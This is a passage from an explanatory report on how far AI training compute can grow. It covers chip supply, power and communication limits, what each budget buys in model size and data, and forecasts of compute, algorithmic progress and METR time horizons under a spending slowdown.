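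To project what would happen next, Epoch AI compared two trends. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. If every run had lasted exactly one year, the compute supplied by the same hardware would have grown only 3.2-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 2,500 and the second by about 340.

Once runs stop getting longer, developers could return to the faster rate only by adding chips more quickly. The total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year. Even if the largest run's compute grew 3.2-fold a year, the run would use a rising share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. If its share stopped rising and the total kept growing at the same rate, the largest run's compute would grow about 64-fold in five years.

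### Communication between chips and between sites

Adding chips speeds up a training run only up to a point. Each layer of a language model works on the output of the one before it, so when many chips share the work of a layer, they have to exchange results before the next layer can start. Training also adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of data, so one batch has to finish before the next begins.

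In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that these exchanges and other unavoidable delays take about 110 microseconds per layer for each batch when the eight chips of one server share the work, and about 400 microseconds when many servers in an extremely large cluster share it. At 400 microseconds per layer, a model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.4 seconds per batch, however many chips its developer bought, so it could process about 59 million batches in nine months. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the size that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, the model could train on 3.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A compute-optimal run on that much data would use about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 7,000 times as much as Grok 4.

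Developers could raise this limit by using larger batches, although beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch adds little. They could also put more chips in each server, connect servers more directly or design models with fewer layers.

Developers can get around local power shortages by training a model across several sites. Each site can process part of a batch and exchange proposed parameter changes with the others once per batch, so distance matters less than it does between chips in one server. Epoch AI considered a fibre-optic loop 11,000 kilometres long, enough to connect the major American data centres. Each exchange would take about 0.11 seconds, which would still allow a training run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days.

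The amount of data the sites must exchange is a tighter constraint. With one of the best network switches of 2024 on each connection, the sites would need about five seconds to exchange updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit the largest run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using 8 to 32 of the faster switches expected by 2030 would raise this limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Developers could pay for this upgrade fairly easily, since fibre and switches cost little compared with the chips.

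Training one model across several sites could give a developer more computing power, but it would not ease a worldwide shortage of chips. Google reportedly used several data centres for Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among models trained on more than one cluster. Some of those clusters may have been close together, and Epoch AI still considers training across separate campuses uncommon and unproven at the largest scale. Combining New Carlisle and Madison, two of the sites Amazon has built for Anthropic, would provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2.

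### Which limit comes first

Which limit is tightest depends on the size of the budget. The table starts from the hardware's purchase price. The second column gives the amortised cost of a six-month run on new chips, using Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. The power figures assume 45 megawatts per billion dollars, the ratio in Pilz and colleagues' projection for 2030.

| Hardware | Amortised cost of run | Power | First limit | Likely wait |
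|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.15 billion | 0.05 GW | delivery of chips | about 6 months |
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.5 GW | data centre and its power supply | 1–3 years |
| $100 billion | $15 billion | 4.5 GW | power at a single site | 2–3 years or more |
| $1 trillion | $150 billion | 45 GW | chip production | at least 4–5 years |

A developer with $1 billion can put its chips in an existing data centre. At $10 billion it needs a very large site of its own, but the leading companies already have several and could start sooner by moving other work elsewhere.

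A $100 billion cluster would use about twice as much power as Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site now under construction. Its owner would probably have to split it across several sites and train the model with a method that nobody has yet demonstrated at that scale. The cluster would also need so many chips that buying them would affect the price for everyone else.

At $1 trillion, the developer would have to buy more than a year's worth of the world's AI hardware, since companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and everything in them. That would require new chip factories. The cluster would also need more power than New York State uses at its peak, which is about 31 GW according to Epoch AI. At the prices projected for 2030, a nine-month training run on the cluster would use about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the point where communication delays would start to matter.

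## What a given budget buys: compute, model size and growth after budgets level off

A training budget buys compute, which the developer divides between a larger model and more training data. Converting a budget into a model size therefore takes two steps, and both depend on assumptions that can change the answer several-fold.

### From dollars to parameters

Berg and Ho's estimate of what hardware costs is a convenient starting point. They assume that a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, which corresponds to an H100 at about $45,000 with its share of the servers and network. If the chip works for four years (126 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

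FLOP per dollar = 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸

Grok 4's estimated cost and compute imply almost the same figure, 1.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula leaves out electricity, which made up about 8 per cent of Grok 4's amortised cost.

The second step uses a simple rule for the compute that training takes:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a language model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

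Liu (2023), in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, explains how Hoffmann and other DeepMind researchers looked for the best balance between model size and data in 2022. They trained a few hundred language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the errors:

error = 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28 + 1.69

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A larger model reduces only the first term and more data reduces only the second, so it pays to increase both. The researchers also estimated the best balance directly from their results. By that estimate, parameters and data should both grow with the square root of compute, at about 17 tokens per parameter in Liu's version. The usual rule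 of thumb is 20, which gives:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

The table applies these formulas to four budgets. The budget is the amortised cost of the final run, except in the last column. There it must cover the full purchase price of the chips, which the run uses for six months, an eighth of their working life.

| Budget | Compute, FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameters if the budget buys the chips |
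|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 3 trillion | 61 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| $10 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 190 trillion | 3.4 trillion |
| $100 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 trillion | 610 trillion | 11 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 100 trillion | 1,900 trillion | 34 trillion |

Because compute rises with the square of the parameter count, a hundred times the money buys a model only ten times as large. The gain in accuracy is smaller still. In Liu's version of the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the error above the 1.69 floor, so going from $1 billion to $1 trillion would remove about two-thirds of it.

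The lower rows extend the rule far beyond the experiments behind it. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained to test the rule, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and a $1 trillion run would use almost two million times as much. At that scale, solving the error formula for the best balance gives a model of about 20 trillion parameters trained on 10 quadrillion tokens, which is noticeably different from the direct estimate.

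Some writers have wondered about a model as large as a human brain. Liu supposes that it would need one parameter for each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would then take 1.2 × 10³² FLOP:

cost = 1.2 × 10³² ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ ≈ $110 trillion

That is close to a year of world output. Training would also need 20 quadrillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range for the data that might be available by 2030. But the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses is uncertain. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used 2 × 10¹⁴, and a model with that many parameters would cost about $4 trillion. Neither figure is an estimate of what human-level AI would cost, because nobody knows whether one parameter is equivalent to one synapse.

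### The same budgets with newer chips

The H100 is now an old chip. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares 24 AI chips by what buyers paid for the chip alone, without its server. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for more than half of spending on AI chips in late 2025, delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.88 times as much, but that figure is based on Google's own cost of procuring the chip, and an outside customer would pay more.

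| Budget | H100 | GB300 | TPU v6e at Google's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 7.4 trillion |
| $10 billion | 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 23 trillion |
| $100 billion | 30 trillion | 46 trillion | 74 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 100 trillion | 150 trillion | 230 trillion |

With GB300s, the dense model of 10¹⁵ parameters would cost about $46 trillion instead of $110 trillion.

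These figures may overstate the gains, because Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can score well by doing fast arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which developers may be unable to use for all of a training run.

How much compute a budget buys on Nvidia's newest design, Vera Rubin, depends heavily on numerical precision. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 chips costs $7.8 million, or about $108,000 per chip, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's speed at 16-bit precision at only 1.6 times that of the previous generation, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much compute as in the H100 calculation. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* gives a training speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP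 per second at 4-bit precision, at which a dollar buys about 15 times as much as in the H100 calculation. A $1 billion budget would train a model of 4 trillion parameters at 16-bit precision and nearly 12 trillion at 4-bit.

Nvidia claims that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation, which is closer to the 4-bit gain than to the 16-bit one. Higher component prices offset part of the improvement. Memory accounts for about $2 million of the Rubin rack's estimated cost, over five times as much as in a GB300 rack.

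### Corrections to the simple calculation

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so a $1 billion budget could train a model with 30 trillion parameters if it used a tenth of them for each token. The same design would cut the cost of a 10¹⁵-parameter model from $110 trillion to about $1.1 trillion, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would apply only to the active ones. The saving is smaller than it looks, since an inactive parameter adds less to a model's ability than an active one and still takes up memory. Models with the same total parameter count can therefore differ widely in both cost and quality.

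Developers also depart from the compute-optimal balance because they pay to run a model as well as to train it. Running a dense model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Running the model has therefore used as much compute as training did when it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the compute-optimal $1 billion model, that is about 180 trillion tokens.

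A developer that expects heavy use will do better with a smaller model trained on more tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, $1 billion would train a model of 1.4 trillion parameters on 140 trillion tokens. It would be slightly less accurate than the compute-optimal model but 55 per cent cheaper to run. Meta went much further with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which it trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. It used the same text to train the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, implying some 40 tokens per parameter.

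Longer training makes any shortage of text worse. Even the compute-optimal $1 billion model needs 61 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. At Liu's conversion rates of 1.4 tokens per word and 120,000 words per book, that equals about 360 million books. Google Books held about 40 million titles in 2019, according to Finnveden.

Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the data available by 2030 is 400 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run on all of it would cost about $43 billion, or about $19 billion on GB300s. With a larger budget, the developer could only make the model bigger. A $1 trillion run on the same data would produce a model with about 460 trillion parameters and less than one token per parameter, far below the compute-optimal ratio. At Epoch AI's highest estimate of 20 quadrillion tokens, data would not limit any budget in the table.

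The range is wide because it depends on whether video, images and text written by other models can replace ordinary text. Finnveden listed several such substitutes in 2020, including private emails and the task of predicting the pixels in a video. He thought switching to poorer data might make training up to ten times as expensive. If it did cost ten times as much, a developer would need $10 billion to get the results the table gives for $1 billion.

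Reinforcement learning takes money away from pretraining. Suppose a developer spends half of a $1 billion budget on reinforcement learning, at 10 per cent utilisation instead of 40. The pretraining half pays for a compute-optimal model of 2.2 trillion parameters instead of 3 trillion. The reinforcement learning half buys only a quarter as many operations, so the whole run uses 38 per cent less compute than the table shows. The developer may still get a more useful model, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to solve problems without improving its prediction of text, which is what the error formula covers.

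Reasoning models cost more to use because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If each answer takes ten times as many tokens, the cost of use matches the training cost, at 180 trillion tokens, after a tenth as many questions. This gives the developer another reason to choose a smaller model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the recent improvement on difficult benchmarks had come from models that cost more to run, although the price of reaching any given score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

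### Finnveden's 2020 estimate

Finnveden asked how far developers could afford to scale up GPT-3. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes on 11 kinds of task, such as translation, arithmetic and questions about a paragraph. He plotted the models' scores against their error in predicting text, and extended the trend with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He then used a scaling law that OpenAI had published earlier in 2020 to estimate how much compute models would need to reach each lower error.

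At the prices he assumed, a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Nearly perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, which would cost around $1 billion. He thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software would probably reduce this to $10–100 billion, even allowing for shortages of data, and cheaper hardware would reduce it to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. For comparison, Google was spending about $30 billion a year on research and development.

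Grok 4, trained with about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, has since passed the first of these milestones. A dollar bought about four times as much compute as Finnveden had assumed. Scores also rose faster than he expected. He wrote that he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute led straight to near-perfect results. GPT-4 used about 70 times GPT-3's compute and, in OpenAI's own tests, scored 95 per cent on HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks in his data. OpenAI had also improved its data and methods, so this result doesn't show that he misjudged the effect of compute alone.

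His scaling law gave too much weight to model size. It implied that the best amount of data grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so that compute rises with the 1.74th power of model size instead of its square. OpenAI had used similar reasoning for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a 51-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

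Finnveden also worried about the cost of running such large models. He calculated when a single word would cost a cent, a price that would rule out many small tasks, but falling prices have made running costs much less of a problem. He expected near-perfect scores to be enough to automate customer service, personal assistance and routine programming, but probably not most of the economy. Anthropic's sales to businesses that use its models to write software support the first half of that prediction.

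### Growth after budgets level off

Reaching a spending ceiling would slow the growth of compute without ending it, because chips would keep improving and the ceiling could rise with the economy. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2027. Estimates of chip improvement differ more. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gives a factor of 1.3 a year for Epoch AI, whose newer estimate, based on the chips that companies actually bought since 2023, is 1.49. If budgets grow by 3 per cent a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.3:

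years for tenfold compute = 1 ÷ log₁₀(1.03 × 1.3) ≈ 7.9

| What happens to budgets and chips | Growth in compute per year | Years for tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend in training compute | 5 times | 1.4 |
| Slightly slower trend | 4 times | 1.7 |
| Budgets rise 24 per cent, chips 1.3 times | 1.61 times | 4.8 |
| Budgets rise 3 per cent, chips 1.49 times | 1.53 times | 5.4 |
| Budgets rise 3 per cent, chips 1.3 times | 1.34 times | 7.9 |
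| Budgets rise 3 per cent, chips stop improving | 1.03 times | 78 |

The 24 per cent in the third row is the recent growth in operating cash flow at the largest technology companies. A compute-optimal model's parameter count would take twice as long to grow tenfold as its training compute would. That is about 16 years if budgets rise 3 per cent a year and chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year.

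Better algorithms would make progress faster than these figures suggest. Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic progress into a single measure called effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run using the same amount of compute has twice the effective compute.

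Estimates of this gain vary widely. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) used a doubling time of 8.4 months for language models, or a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 4.8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 37. The second interval is so wide because the paper estimated the gain indirectly. It calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the improvement in AI systems, then subtracted the growth in actual compute. A small error in the estimate of how strongly abilities respond to compute therefore causes a large error in the result.

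The table combines these gains with compute growth of 1.34 times a year. The lowest rate comes from OpenAI's older study of image recognition.

| Gain from algorithms per year | Basis | Years for tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | OpenAI, image recognition | 3.0 |
| 1.9 times | low end for both Scharre and Whitfill and colleagues | 2.5 |
| 2.7 times | Scharre's central estimate | 1.8 |
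| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate | 1.5 |
| 37 times | high end for Whitfill and colleagues | 0.6 |

With either central estimate, effective compute after a ceiling would grow about as fast as raw compute does now. That would still be much slower than the current growth in effective compute. Compute now grows by a factor of 5 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5, which together would multiply effective compute by ten in under ten months.

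### Scharre's projection

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, projected what would happen if growth in budgets slowed gradually. He started from GPT-4, whose training he put at $50 million and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. He assumed that costs at first doubled every 9.7 months and that the doubling time lengthened by 1.5 months each year. He called this rate of slowing arbitrary and said the result was an illustration, not a prediction. In his most constrained version, chips also improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035, as transistors approach the size of an atom.

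| | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the trend continued | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| Cost with slowing growth | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| Compute with slowing growth and chip limits, FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Effective compute relative to GPT-4 | 60 times | 20,000 times | 3 million times | 200 million times | 10 billion times |

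The slowing version has been more accurate so far. For mid-2025, it implies a cost of roughly $400 million to $550 million in 2022 dollars and compute of 5 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the constant trend implies a cost of at least $650 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $450 million in 2022 dollars and used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But one model isn't enough to show which path is right, and the two had not yet diverged much by 2025.

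If spending kept growing at a constant rate, a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would arrive in 2028 and cost about $10 billion. If spending growth slowed but chips kept improving, the run would arrive only two years later, in 2030. Scharre put the limit for private companies at tens of billions of dollars a year. Spending would reach that limit in the late 2020s at a constant growth rate, and in the mid-2030s if growth slowed.

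In Scharre's table, better algorithms account for most of the growth in effective compute in the 2030s. Between 2030 and 2036, compute rises 11-fold and effective compute more than 3,000-fold. This follows from his assumption, which he doubted, that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Researchers might put more effort into algorithms once they could no longer rely on larger budgets. But they may have found many of the recent improvements only because growing budgets paid for more experiments. In that case, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

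### What a compute slowdown would do to AI capabilities

If AI fails to earn enough and companies cut their investment, further progress will depend more on algorithms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). How much progress to expect would then depend on whether algorithms can improve without more compute, which Scharre doubts.

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which they cannot. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

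The model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, which also take compute. New ideas get harder to find as methods improve. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency can therefore grow only in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total:

growth in time horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth in research compute

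The growth rates are logarithmic, as in the earlier formulas. *e* measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and *r* measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *e* at 0.454 and take 0.95 for *r* from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much research compute makes the horizon about eight times as long. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

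The model requires *e* to stay constant as compute rises. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two groups of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each group differ in size but share training methods. The horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, across about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups, and 95 per cent after a correction for models that were far from compute-optimal. The line flattened a little at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

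The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, as The Information reported it in September 2025. In that projection, compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown.

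A sharper slowdown would have a much larger effect. If annual growth in research compute fell from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.34, as in the case of budgets tied to GDP, the doubling time of the horizon would rise from seven months to more than three years by the same formula.

Whitfill and colleagues checked two of their assumptions. When they let the number of researchers also affect algorithmic progress, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. When they allowed for the flattening at the top of the line, the delays became longer, and a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability came seven years late instead of two.

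The model's main weakness is that it leaves out a case many researchers take seriously, in which AI systems do so much of the research that algorithms improve quickly without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast would fail once this began.

Recent data also fit the model poorly. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis, the horizons of newer models have doubled about every 3.5 months. If horizons always grew in proportion to compute, compute growth should have doubled too, but chip sales show no such increase. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. A broader index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning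 models.

Reinforcement learning may explain the mismatch. A contributor to the online discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers rapidly increased the compute they used for it until it nearly matched the compute used for pretraining, as it did for Grok 4. They can do this only once, so the speed-up would be temporary and would bring later progress forward by less than a year. This is plausible, but the discussion doesn't directly measure the effect. If it is right, the seven-month trend is the better basis for a long forecast, but if the faster trend reflects a lasting improvement in methods, the delays would be shorter.

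The compute projection behind the forecast is also out of date, because OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026 and its revenue then levelled off. The slowdown could therefore come earlier or later than 2028, and its timing affects the forecast as much as the model does.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock*, both from late 2026, use a different relationship between compute and progress. They study how to pace or restrict AI development, not how budgets will evolve, and start from the point where AI can automate the engineering side of AI research. In both, the speed of progress depends on how much compute researchers have, whether or not that amount is growing, and four times as much compute doubles the speed. Progress also speeds up as AI improves. With the same compute, AI that is better than top human experts does research ten times as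 fast as the AI at the starting point.

On these assumptions, freezing compute would delay progress but never stop it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute normally doubles every six months. If going from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists would take one year at that pace, it would take about 17 months with compute frozen at its starting level. If it would normally take two years, it would take more than four with the freeze. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same freeze would push the time horizon's growth rate towards zero.
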